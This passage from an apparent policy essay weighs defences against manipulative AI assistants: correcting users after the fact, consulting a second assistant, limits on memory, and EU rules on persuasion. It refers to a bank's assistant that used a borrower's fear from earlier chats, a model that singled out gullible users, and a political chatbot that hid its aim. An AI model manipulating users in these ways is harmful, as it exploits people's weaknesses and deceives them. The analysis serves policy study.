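Corrections can work well after someone has been manipulated, as when a second AI reversed the false conspiracy beliefs that the first had created. The second AI had the whole transcript, and so does any company that stores its users' conversations. If a company discovered a manipulative update, it could therefore contact the people affected and correct specific claims. Few companies would volunteer to do this, so a regulator might have to order it.

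People can also consult a second AI before they act. The borrower could give the bank's offer to an assistant from another company and ask for the cheapest way to borrow £5,000. If it found the credit union, she would save £1,080. If she asked instead whether the loan was a good idea, an assistant inclined to agree with her might approve it. The second assistant also needs to be independent of the first, but assistants from different companies may run on the same model.

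The conspiracy experiments only partly support this defence, because the researchers supplied the second AI and told it what to rebut. On their own, people may not see a reason to consult one, since few of Sabour and colleagues' participants mentioned a hidden motive. Checking every large purchase or contract as a habit would be safer than waiting until something seems wrong.

Limits on memory and personalisation would probably do little against ordinary political persuasion, because personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the large British study. Limits may matter more when a system exploits a particular weakness. The bank's assistant had information about the employer's warning only from earlier chats, and Williams and Carroll's model identified gullible users from background notes about them. Without memory of the earlier chats, the bank's assistant would have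 to get the borrower to mention her fear again, though users can also reveal a weakness within a single conversation.

Experiments lasting one conversation are also weak evidence of what an assistant could do with years of memory. Until someone tests that, turning memory off for conversations about money, health and relationships is a sensible precaution, though it may make the advice less useful.

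### Protecting advocacy and useful advice

Rules against influence could also restrict influence that people value. In its guidelines, the European Commission tries to prevent this by exempting lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide. It also says persuasion aligns "interests and benefits for both parties". Read strictly, that would deny the exemption to a charity's chatbot that asks for donations, since the donor gains little except satisfaction. The guidelines also count effects on how people form opinions, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective. A cautious company might respond by making its assistant less willing to tell smokers plainly that they should quit.

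The requirement of significant harm prevents much of this overreach. For example, the European Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. But it also leaves a gap in politics. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. The chatbot that argued about economic policy for eight weeks, with its aim hidden from every user, would therefore probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a).

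Lawmakers could close this gap by lowering the harm threshold, but officials would then have to decide which political arguments are manipulative, and a government could use that power against its opponents. Requiring campaigns to disclose their aims is less dangerous because campaigns could still argue for whatever they liked.

That disclosure might also harm honest campaigns. In the British experiment, people who learned the chatbot's aim and instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same reaction and persuade fewer people, though the reaction might be milder because the chatbot would have no order to conceal its goal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cannot show how much of the reaction was due to the concealment, because its participants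 learned of the aim and the concealment together.
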